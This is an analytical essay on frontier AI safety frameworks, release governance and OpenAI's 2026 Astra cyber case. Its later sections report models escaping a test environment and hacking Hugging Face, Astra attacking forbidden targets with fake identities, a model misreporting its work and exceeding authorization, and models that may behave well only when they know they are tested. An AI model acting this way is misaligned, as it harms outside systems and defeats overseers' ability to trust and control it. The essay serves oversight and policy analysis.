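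Two of the claims concern alignment. One is that the model applies human values in unfamiliar situations. The other is that it follows instructions reliably and that those instructions rule out the harm. OpenAI would look for evidence by having testers tempt the model into deception or other bad behaviour, and by checking reports from earlier use. The critic objected that a model could behave well in every test and take a catastrophic action only rarely, after release. If so, good behaviour in tests would not distinguish an aligned model from a deceptive one. This objection is more pressing now that models can often recognise a test.

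OpenAI's other two claims don't require anyone to trust the model. The oversight claim is that people and other AI systems watch the model and will stop it before it does harm. The system architecture claim is that the model can't do the harm because it lacks internet access, passwords, or any way to keep itself running. OpenAI suggests testing oversight by training a deliberately hostile agent, or having a person play one, to see whether the monitors catch it. It would test the restrictions with "canary evaluations", in which a model tries to break out of an easier version of the real controls. If the model can't escape the easier version, the real controls are probably secure against it.

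These tests are more convincing because testers build a hostile agent themselves instead of having to find hostility in the model. But testers must assume that the model isn't much smarter than that agent and isn't holding back on the canary. The critic was "very concerned" about relying on the alignment claims, but thought oversight and restricted design could be good if OpenAI worked out the details.

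OpenAI has since moved towards requiring several of these protections at once. In August 2026, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described monitoring, alignment and security as "three reinforcing safeguards", and the company promised to revise the framework to bring them together. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* outlined the same approach by stage, with isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against both misuse and misalignment after release.

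Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a fuller argument about misalignment. It divides the case into eight main claims and gives a rough likelihood for many of them. Anthropic considers its models "very unlikely" to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found. If they do have one, it considers its other protections only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. These ratings show that the case depends mainly on the misalignment being absent. OpenAI's framework doesn't require a Safeguards Report to include such ratings.

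### Security controls

Refusals and monitors can't stop someone who has stolen the weights, so OpenAI also requires security practices for High models. Staff must work out who might attack and how, and set up several barriers, including encryption and separated networks. They must limit each employee's access to what the job requires, have more than one person approve changes to critical systems, and keep people on call around the clock to respond to incidents. Outside auditors must check the controls regularly.

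These are sensible practices, but most large technology companies would claim to follow them. OpenAI doesn't specify which attackers the controls should keep out, and a defence that would stop a criminal gang might not stop a national intelligence service. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve companies' frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave OpenAI 10%, the lowest mark, for how clearly it stated what security would be enough. G42, from the United Arab Emirates, got 90%, partly because it named the kinds of thief it meant to keep out, including state-sponsored ones.

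### How much risk is "sufficiently" little?

OpenAI announced "stronger requirements" for what it means to sufficiently minimize a risk when it published version 2 of its framework (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). The procedure is more detailed than before. But OpenAI has never attached a number to the standard, such as the highest chance of severe harm it would accept from a release, so a reader can't tell whether a one-in-a-thousand chance would be low enough.

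There would be strong evidence in favour of a release if staff had recorded the efficacy thresholds before testing, outside experts with more skill and money than the expected attacker had failed to get usable help, and monitors had caught planted attempts early enough for someone to act. The safeguards would be inadequate if a novice could find a jailbreak that worked on every stage of making a weapon, or if reviewers took a week to notice a conversation that gave the user all the help they needed in an afternoon. A path to harm that nobody had listed would also be a serious failure. A single harmful answer to an expert attacker would be much weaker evidence of inadequacy, because other safeguards may still stop the attacker.

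Most real evidence will fall somewhere between these, where the standard gives little help. For example, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI judged that a model called Astra met the standard. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, but did not say what score Astra needed to pass.

The critic's main complaint was that OpenAI had described types of safeguard without stating any level of assurance, so that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Coggins and colleagues concluded that the framework guarantees no risk mitigation, because OpenAI asks its staff and leaders to take certain steps but nothing compels them to. This seems too strong as a description of how a company works, since employees usually follow written procedures, but it fairly describes what an outsider could hold OpenAI to. OpenAI calls its lists of safeguards illustrative and warns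 readers not to treat them as a checklist.

Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies, including OpenAI, had set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. OpenAI got the highest mark, 75%, for describing in words what its safeguards against misuse should achieve. The scores cover only what companies have written down, so a company may have stricter targets in private.

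Labs have reasonable grounds for relying on judgment rather than fixed numbers. With a jailbreak rate of only 1%, a user who makes a hundred independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Whether that matters depends on what the answer contains and whether monitors would have stopped the user by the tenth attempt. A lab with a fixed target might also choose easy attacks for its test. And there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate the probability of the next one. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described safety cases, the structured arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use, as an "aspirational north star". The company considered it hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new levels of capability bring unprecedented complexity.

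This explains why OpenAI can't give a reliable figure for the overall risk, but not why it can't publish the efficacy thresholds that its procedure requires staff to set. Anthropic has shown that a lab can commit to a checkable result. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that found jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on 6 October, nearly three months early, after comparing its automated system with reward programmes it had run from April to September. The comparison measures how well Anthropic can find weaknesses, and some may remain, but Anthropic did name it in advance.

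### When a rival releases a dangerous model first

Under the marginal-risk clause, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. Marginal risk is the risk that OpenAI's own release would add once the other developer's model is available.

OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that the situation has arisen. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area of risk if it meets three conditions:

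- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Suppose a rival publishes the weights of a model that can coach a novice through making a known pathogen, and anyone can remove its refusals. OpenAI has a model of similar ability but requires users to prove their identity before it answers detailed questions about viruses. OpenAI would like to drop this check because it annoys biology students. Its staff would first have to download the rival's model, test it and confirm that the refusals can be removed. They would then have to argue that an attacker would gain little from OpenAI's model beyond what the rival's already provides. That argument is weaker if the rival's model needs expensive hardware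 or is worse at explaining why an experiment failed. If the argument succeeds, OpenAI could announce the change and drop the identity check, while keeping its refusals, monitoring and bans, with evidence that these still make its model safer than the rival's.

In this example, the requirement to keep safeguards stronger than the rival's does very little, because the rival has no effective safeguards and almost anything would be better. The limit depends almost entirely on the word "meaningfully", and OpenAI decides what that means. The clause could also allow safeguards to weaken in steps. One lab could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer, and another could then cite both to justify lowering its own. Each change would look small next to the risk that already exists.

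Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the AI critic Gary Marcus both immediately warned of a race to the bottom, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Stelling and colleagues objected more precisely that such clauses tie a lab's standards to what the industry does, and no longer to how much risk is acceptable.

The argument for the clause is that safeguards burden legitimate users and add little safety if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* approves of the clause but doubts that OpenAI would keep its safeguards stricter than a rival's. A lab under pressure may lower its standards anyway, and the clause at least makes it easier for OpenAI to admit doing so.

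A rival's release may also let OpenAI accept weaker safeguards without announcing a change. OpenAI tells the SAG to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", including rivals' models and their safeguards, when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. A rival's careless release could therefore make OpenAI's existing safeguards look sufficient in an ordinary review. Only the marginal-risk clause requires OpenAI to announce a change, and OpenAI doesn't explain how the two provisions fit together.

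### The same requirement at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks every lab should do. In version 3.4 of its policy, listed as current on its website in early December 2026, it promises to keep protections on any model that reaches its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, including automated filters at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers", exemptions for trusted users, rewards for finding jailbreaks, and security controls. This is more specific than OpenAI's promise, because an outsider could in principle compare new filters with old ones.

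Anthropic recommends that every AI developer make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it. It expects to meet this standard itself but gives no guarantee. The wording has the same gap as "sufficiently minimize", and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument. It would prefer that outside bodies judge the arguments.

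Anthropic also weighs marginal risk, in the Risk Reports it publishes every few months. If it goes ahead partly because its model adds little to the existing risk, the report needs approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the company's directors (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). OpenAI has no such extra step. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they prove more effective and cost about the same, so a careful rival could raise Anthropic's standards. It no longer promises to pause when its safeguards fall short. However, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that in November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models to let its safety measures keep up.

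Google DeepMind is clearest about security. The framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed in 2025 matched capability thresholds to a scale from the research organisation RAND, which grades security by the strength of the attacker it can resist. At level 4, for example, a lab should be able to stop a state from stealing its model weights. Google DeepMind also explained why particular abilities called for particular levels, and Stelling and colleagues gave it the highest mark of the twelve, 50%, for connecting its protections to the dangers they address. It was vaguer than OpenAI about acceptable risk. It tied its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase, and it set no criteria for acceptable risk from misalignment because it regarded its misalignment thresholds as exploratory.

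## Who has the final say on a release?

At OpenAI, the chief executive decides whether to release a model, but a board committee can block the release. The chief executive's authority comes from Appendix B of version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. The committee's power comes mostly from agreements OpenAI made with two state attorneys general six months after publishing that version.

### The route through Appendix B

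The SAG reads the Capabilities Report and any Safeguards Report, then sends a recommendation, with its reasons, to "OpenAI Leadership", which OpenAI defines as the chief executive or a designee. OpenAI asks the SAG to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

The chief executive or designee then decides whether to release the model and accepts any residual risk. OpenAI doesn't limit who the designee can be, so a chief executive could hand the decision to the head of safety or to the executive in charge of the product. Leadership also controls the staff and money for safeguards. If the SAG warns that a coming model will need better monitoring, leadership decides whether anyone builds that monitoring.

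OpenAI's board of directors has the final say, and can reverse a decision or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee has "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and demand reports.

The SAG depends heavily on the people it advises. Leadership appoints its members and chair, and can renew the members' one-year terms. OpenAI says it keeps terms short to combine fresh perspectives with continuity, but this also lets leadership drop a troublesome member by not renewing their term. The chair makes any final decision the SAG needs, so a chair could settle a split in the group. Members have some independence because they are senior staff who can resign and explain why.

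OpenAI also wrote that leadership can decide without the SAG's participation, because the SAG "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The clause is obviously meant to keep the SAG from blocking a launch by never finishing its review. But OpenAI didn't limit it to cases where the SAG is stalling, or to emergencies, which have a separate fast-track procedure. Read literally, the clause lets a chief executive approve a release before the SAG has met.

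Changes to the framework follow the same route. The SAG reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides.

### What the attorneys general secured

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. Its nonprofit parent kept the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, supervise charities and had been reviewing the plan. Both agreed not to object in return for commitments from OpenAI. The commitments to Delaware are in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), and the California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum of understanding with the company.

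Under both agreements, the SSC can require safeguards or stop a release altogether, even if the model's risk falls within the thresholds for release. This lets the committee act on risks well outside the tracked categories. It could, for example, hold back a model that is below High in all of them but often lies to users about its work.

This is more authority than Appendix B gives the SSC. Under the appendix, the SSC reviews decisions and only the board can reverse them. OpenAI had not updated the framework by September 2026, so anyone who relied on it alone would underestimate the SSC's authority.

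The SSC belongs to the nonprofit, not the company. Its chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and may not sit on the company's. The agreements name Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. He can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives the same information as the company's directors.

Most of this was already in place. The nonprofit's board had set out the committee's authority in a written consent in September 2024, and Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed the existing position (Fortune, 2025). The main change is that the nonprofit must notify California's attorney general before it makes any material change to the committee's authority, though it doesn't need permission.

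California also obtained a promise that the company and the nonprofit would sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This could matter more than the power to halt a release, because a release that needs approval can't go ahead until the committee agrees, even if the committee hasn't noticed a problem. However, the memorandum ties the right to "current practice" before the restructuring without describing that practice. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by advocacy groups that had opposed the restructuring, pointed out that OpenAI has neither published the contractual language nor explained which actions count as safety and security. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether every major release needs the SSC's approval.

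The agreements also require the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security issues, and not the financial interests of stockholders. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. This rule is unusually strong for a company, but it applies only to directors, and Appendix B gives the release decision to the chief executive or a designee, neither of whom has to be a director (though Sam Altman, the current chief executive, is one). The mission also doesn't settle the hard cases, because a director could honestly believe that releasing a useful but risky model benefits humanity more than delaying it.

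### Who sits on the committee, and whether it has used its power

The SSC was not independent at first. When the board formed it in May 2024, its members were Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman, according to OpenAI (2024). Altman, the chief executive, therefore sat on the committee meant to oversee his own decisions. The committee's job was to make recommendations to the full board. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June.

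After a 90-day review, the committee recommended changes to its structure. The Decoder reported that it then consisted of Kolter, the chair; D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Nakasone; and Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Altman and Taylor were no longer members. In September 2026, Kolter was still chair and the other three were still OpenAI directors, which suggests the membership hasn't changed.

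These four have fewer business ties to OpenAI than the rest of the board. *Not For Private Gain* found that six of the nonprofit's ten directors had commercial links to OpenAI or its market. Only one of the six, D'Angelo, was on the committee in 2024. His company, Quora, runs the chatbot platform Poe, which is a major OpenAI customer.

But D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman also sit on the company's board, so Kolter is the only committee member who doesn't. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, thought the committee needed more independence. "I hope that a truly independent body will do a better job", he said in San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*. The agreements give OpenAI a year to have at least one more director who serves only on the nonprofit's board. In September 2026, a month before the deadline, OpenAI had not named one.

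The best evidence that the SSC uses its power is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". The committee had also caused delays on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review. Kolter said the company had not pushed back.

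This is good evidence that the SSC does more than receive briefings, and it suggests that the committee reviews at least some models before release. But the testimony leaves out which models the committee delayed, for how long and why. Because nobody opposed the delays, they don't show what would happen if a chief executive refused to wait.

The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 shows why staff might matter. Its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that it didn't need to be stopped. After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed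 testing three days later. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the SSC about these safety and security decisions at the time.

OpenAI later assigned the SSC to oversee its investigation. In a letter to Altman, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked when the committee had learned of the breaches and whether the board or the company had rejected any of its recommendations.

### If the SAG says no and the chief executive says yes

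Suppose OpenAI has a model rated High for biological capability and wants to launch it at a conference in nine days. Hired experts find a jailbreak that gets the model to help with laboratory problems. The monitors catch most of the planted attempts, but reviewers take two days to act on an alert. The SAG concludes that the safeguards don't sufficiently minimize the risk, and recommends either a six-week delay or a launch limited to verified customers. The chief executive thinks the testers were far more skilled than any real attacker, and wants the full launch on time.

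Under Appendix B of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive can reject the recommendation of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The SAG can't appeal, and it can't delay the launch by asking for more tests. OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decision and reasoning, and to publish its own reasoning for major deployments. It doesn't promise to reveal that the SAG disagreed.

OpenAI makes its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) responsible for assessing whether safeguards are sufficient. If the SAG finds a High model's safeguards insufficient, the chief executive can still launch it within the written procedure after looking at the same evidence and honestly disagreeing, but a launch breaks the rule for High models if the chief executive accepts that the safeguards fall short. The two cases would look the same from outside. The distinction is even less clear because the chief executive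 may accept "any residual risks" and the standard has no numerical threshold.

At this point the SSC can halt the release and the board can reverse the decision. To use these powers well, the directors would have to know that the SAG had objected, which path to harm worried it, how far the test results fell short, and that they had nine days. They could learn this in several ways, none of them certain:

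- Senior managers brief the SSC on the safety evaluations for major releases, as The Decoder reported in 2024. In this case the managers would be describing a dispute in which their own chief executive was one side.
- Kolter receives whatever safety information the company's board receives. If nobody sends the SAG's objection to the board, this right doesn't help.
- The SSC can require reports from leadership. A committee that routinely asked for every SAG recommendation would find the objection, but one that waited for a reason to ask might not.
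- Any employee can request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, within limits for very sensitive information, and can raise a concern about a possible violation. The framework doesn't guarantee that the concern will reach the SSC.
- The SAG's chair could simply call Kolter. Nothing in Appendix B forbids it, but the chair would be going over the head of the person who made the appointment.

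OpenAI could close most of this gap by adding a sentence to Appendix B that requires leadership to notify the SSC whenever it rejects the SAG's advice or decides without it, and then to wait a few days before launching. If the SSC's approval right already covers every major release, the committee would review this model before launch anyway, but it might still not hear about the objection.

Timing matters because some releases can't be undone. If the SSC found out a week after launch, it could still order OpenAI to withdraw a model that runs on OpenAI's own servers, and the damage might be small, but it couldn't recall weights that people had already downloaded.

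The directors would also need the courage to act. If the chief executive defied them, the nonprofit's board could remove the company's directors, or the company's board could dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he was back within a week. A director who remembers that might prefer to ask for more data and let the launch slip. The committee seems to have caused many of its delays this way.

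The dispute would probably end in a compromise. The SAG has proposed launching to verified customers only, and a chief executive who accepts that gets something to announce at the conference. The SAG can't forbid a release, but it can make a safer version the easier choice, which may be its most useful form of influence.

### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind decide

Anthropic requires more than one person to agree to a release. Under version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2024, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether the safeguards were good enough. The officer is a staff member whose duties include approving decisions to train and deploy models. The two had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead.

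In the worked disagreement, this arrangement would change the result. An officer who agreed with the safety reviewers could withhold approval, and the chief executive would have to persuade or replace the officer. If the company decided to proceed, the directors would also hear about it before the launch. The officer isn't independent of the company, though. The first two officers were both co-founders of Anthropic, with a large financial stake in its success.

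The Trust influences an ordinary release mostly indirectly, through its power to choose a majority of Anthropic's directors. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company. The Trust can also veto any Risk Report that relies partly on marginal risk, since both it and the board must approve such reports. However, a sufficiently large majority of stockholders can change the Trust's terms without the trustees' consent.

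Google DeepMind gives the decision to committees. In version 2 of its FSF, from February 2025, it named three bodies that might review and approve its response when a model reached an alert threshold: its own AGI Safety Council, its own Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. A council that has to approve a plan has more power than a SAG that only advises. But Google DeepMind listed the three as examples, joined by "and/or", so an outsider can't tell which would decide a given case. Senior employees have led its own two councils, and it has no counterpart to the SSC or the Trust.

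| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises | The SAG | Staff who write the risk assessments, with comments from inside and outside the company | Staff who test the model and plan the response |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a designee | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together (2024 policy) | One or more internal councils (2025 framework) |
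| Who can overrule | The SSC can halt a release; the board can reverse a decision | The board; the Trust and the board must both approve some Risk Reports | The framework names nobody; in practice, Google's senior management |
| Who appoints them | Leadership appoints the SAG; the nonprofit's board appoints the SSC and the company's directors | The company designates the officer; the Trust can choose a majority of the board | The company |

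Meta and xAI have said less about who decides. In its 2025 framework, Meta left the release decision to a leadership team that could approve a model, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. xAI planned, in its 2025 framework, to make particular employees the "owners" of particular risks.

On paper, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the strongest single check at any of these labs, because it has no executives on it and can stop any release for any safety reason. Anthropic's check comes earlier and is harder to bypass by accident, because a second person has to approve before anything goes ahead. Which works better probably depends on how much OpenAI's committee sees before a launch.

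### Should the chief executive decide?

One argument for executive authority is speed. Labs release models often, and evidence about them can change overnight. An advisory group with a veto could hold up a model indefinitely by asking for more tests, since every result is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Its members might also lean too far towards delay, because they would take the blame for a disaster but get no credit for the benefits of releasing a good model on time.

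Another argument is that one named person is easier to hold accountable than a committee, whose members can each blame the others. The SAG's review also concerns severe harm in three tracked areas, while a chief executive can weigh the many other reasons a model might be unfit for release.

OpenAI, for example, confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In testing, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had fallen short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work to users. Neither problem is a tracked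 category, so OpenAI went further than its thresholds required, and it did so shortly before its annual developer conference.

Jain explained that decision in public, but neither news report states whether Altman, a designee or the SSC made it. This weakens the argument from accountability, because the public can't hold a decision-maker responsible without knowing who decided and whether they followed the SAG's advice.

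The main argument against giving executives the final say is that labs have a commercial interest in having the best model on the market. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gave OpenAI credit for the cancellation but called it "negligent and naive" to rely on any private company for such decisions. Jackson noted that some users responded to the news by promising to switch to Anthropic's models, and that competitors might use the delay to get ahead. Jackson would rather have governments assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. The commercial pressure on OpenAI is likely to grow, since it has told employees it will go public in 2027 or sooner.

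The cancellation counts against the crude version of this argument, that a chief executive always releases the model. But it was a fairly easy case, because safety and commercial interest were partly aligned. An assistant that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did is a bad product, and paying customers would soon have noticed. A harder test would be a model that customers love but that endangers other people, such as an excellent biology assistant that also helps a few users make weapons. The chief executive would have strong reasons to launch it, and buyers would have little reason to complain.

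Speed is also a good reason to let one person stop a release, but a weaker reason to let one person start one. Waiting a week for a second approval costs money but rarely endangers anyone, with exceptions such as a model that defenders urgently need to find and fix software flaws. OpenAI could let either the chief executive or the SSC stop a release, and require both to approve one. The approval right that California negotiated may already work this way, but outsiders cannot tell because OpenAI has not published the contract.

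## What happened when an OpenAI model reached the highest threshold?

OpenAI first had to apply its Critical threshold in August 2026. On 7 August it announced that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached Critical capability in cybersecurity. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. In its framework, OpenAI had promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It paused some of the work on Astra but never announced a complete halt, so whether it kept the promise depends on how strictly one reads the framework.

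### From suspicion to release in four weeks

The Astra decisions followed the break-in at Hugging Face. Astra was not involved. The models responsible had been attempting some of the hardest challenges in ExploitGym, a test in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks. After the break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, and decided case by case what could resume. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, Anthropic later found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests. The incidents suggest that a model with strong hacking skills can do harm before its release.

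On the night of 6 August, new test results and expert assessments led OpenAI to conclude that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. The next day OpenAI said it was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of the weights. It also began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that a White House official confirmed OpenAI had volunteered its plans to delay the release.

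On 18 August OpenAI gave a fuller account, saying it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run and a "significant number" of other Astra workloads were still on hold. Smaller-scale training continued, which OpenAI said would help it assess the model's behaviour and check the safeguards.

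OpenAI's most widely reported pause, which lasted two weeks, seems to have been mainly a response to a security failure. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called it the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of development over safety, and linked it to the framework's rule for Critical models. But OpenAI described the pause as already over on 18 August, so it must have begun by about 4 August, before OpenAI had concluded that Astra might be Critical. On 1 September OpenAI wrote that the pause had come after the Hugging Face incident and was meant to harden the training infrastructure. The Critical threshold prompted a narrower step on 7 August, when OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not meet the new controls.

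Anthropic did not follow with its own pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it argued that its guardrails already prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require one. The article also pointed out that neither company was stopping.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. The run was for future versions of Astra, not the one it was about to release. OpenAI later disclosed that it had been training a new internal model since the same date, and that the model showed "unprecedented performance" in mathematics. By 1 September, four days into training, OpenAI was using the model to work on a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. About 10,000 agents running at once solved it by 5 September.

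In *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued from this timetable that nobody could know whether a model only days into its training was aligned. He also argued that pauses in training would not mean much if a few days were enough to overtake Astra. The first point is serious, because 10,000 agents are a large internal deployment. The second is less convincing, because OpenAI used the pause to build isolation and monitoring, which can be worth having even if the pause barely slows progress.

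On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and announced that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm for the model to be released. Two days later it began a staged release. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that businesses got access first, to give them time to fix vulnerabilities. Paying ChatGPT users were due to follow within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). OpenAI let only a small group of testers use Astra for the most advanced cybersecurity work, and planned to extend this access to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

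### Was Astra really Critical?

To reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, a model must be able to attack well-defended systems without human help, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many of them. The table gives some of the evidence, alongside results for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, which the company had rated High. The figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

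| Test | What the model had to do | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into attacks, given the source code and the fix | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitGym | Turn known flaws into working attacks in 869 offline challenges, given a demonstration of each flaw | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break into 22 targets modelled on software OpenAI uses internally, given the source code | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
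| FrontierCyber, run by Irregular | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |

OpenAI ran ExploitBench and ExploitGym without the safeguards it uses in its products, so the scores measure what the model can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from it. OpenAI also distrusted the perfect score, because in one ExploitBench task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw that it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

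Exploiting a known flaw is still some way from meeting the Critical definition. The most relevant evidence came from a test in which OpenAI's security experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. Astra had the source code, web access, standard research tools and up to 64 helper agents. The experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that escaped the browser's protections. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the public version's defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra took less than 12 hours to find unknown flaws in the operating system and use one to gain greater privileges on the machine.

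Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra found serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, including one that let an outsider read and change any data in a widely used database system. It also solved nine of the ten long attack scenarios in CyScenarioBench, where GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none in February. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges in FrontierCyber.

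OpenAI concluded that Astra met the definition of Critical outright, although it could have kept its August wording, that it could not rule out Critical capability. A strict reader could object that a browser and an operating system aren't "many" hardened critical systems. Mowshowitz, who attacked much of the rest of the system card, agreed with the rating. It seems right to me only in the sense that matters for safety, because if it is wrong, it errs on the side of caution.

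### The evidence that Astra was safe to release

OpenAI's main figure on misuse was Astra's 91.5% refusal rate in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favors Astra because OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts that attacker models had written to defeat its earlier models, so it expected those models to do badly. Half the prompts came from an attacker model that wasn't used in Astra's training, which makes the 91.5% more meaningful than the gap between the two models. OpenAI also ran the test without the filters and monitors that it uses in its products.

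Tests that attacked the whole system gave stronger evidence. Four private companies knew more about the safeguards than an ordinary user would, and they found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's automated search did find new jailbreaks that produced help with developing attacks, and OpenAI then added protections against them. Mowshowitz still expected a determined attacker to succeed against the model itself, which would leave the monitoring outside the model as the real defence.

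OpenAI based a misalignment test on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models extremely hard ExploitGym problems and planted a second copy of the answer in nearby infrastructure that they had no permission to attack. At maximum effort and without production safeguards, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol.

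Outside tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, were less reassuring. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked outside targets, for example by inventing fake identities to slip malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. According to Jackson, AISI reported later in September that Astra carried out such attacks more often than previous OpenAI models.

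All these results are hard to interpret because Astra often recognises when it is being tested. Apollo Research found that the model mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Because of this, and because it tested for only three days, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour it saw substantial evidence either way.

Mowshowitz went further and treated Astra's perfect record on the planted target as a warning. He argued that a moderate drop from Sol's rate would have been good news, but that a sudden drop to zero, when the model was certain to be caught, suggests it has learned when to behave. One critic replied that Mowshowitz would have called any number bad news. In the AISI tests, Astra also often suspected a simulation and sometimes attacked anyway, which fits poorly with a model that reliably behaves whenever it suspects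 a test. The AISI results fit better with a model whose good behaviour depends heavily on how clearly someone has stated the limits.

### Monitoring a model that reveals less

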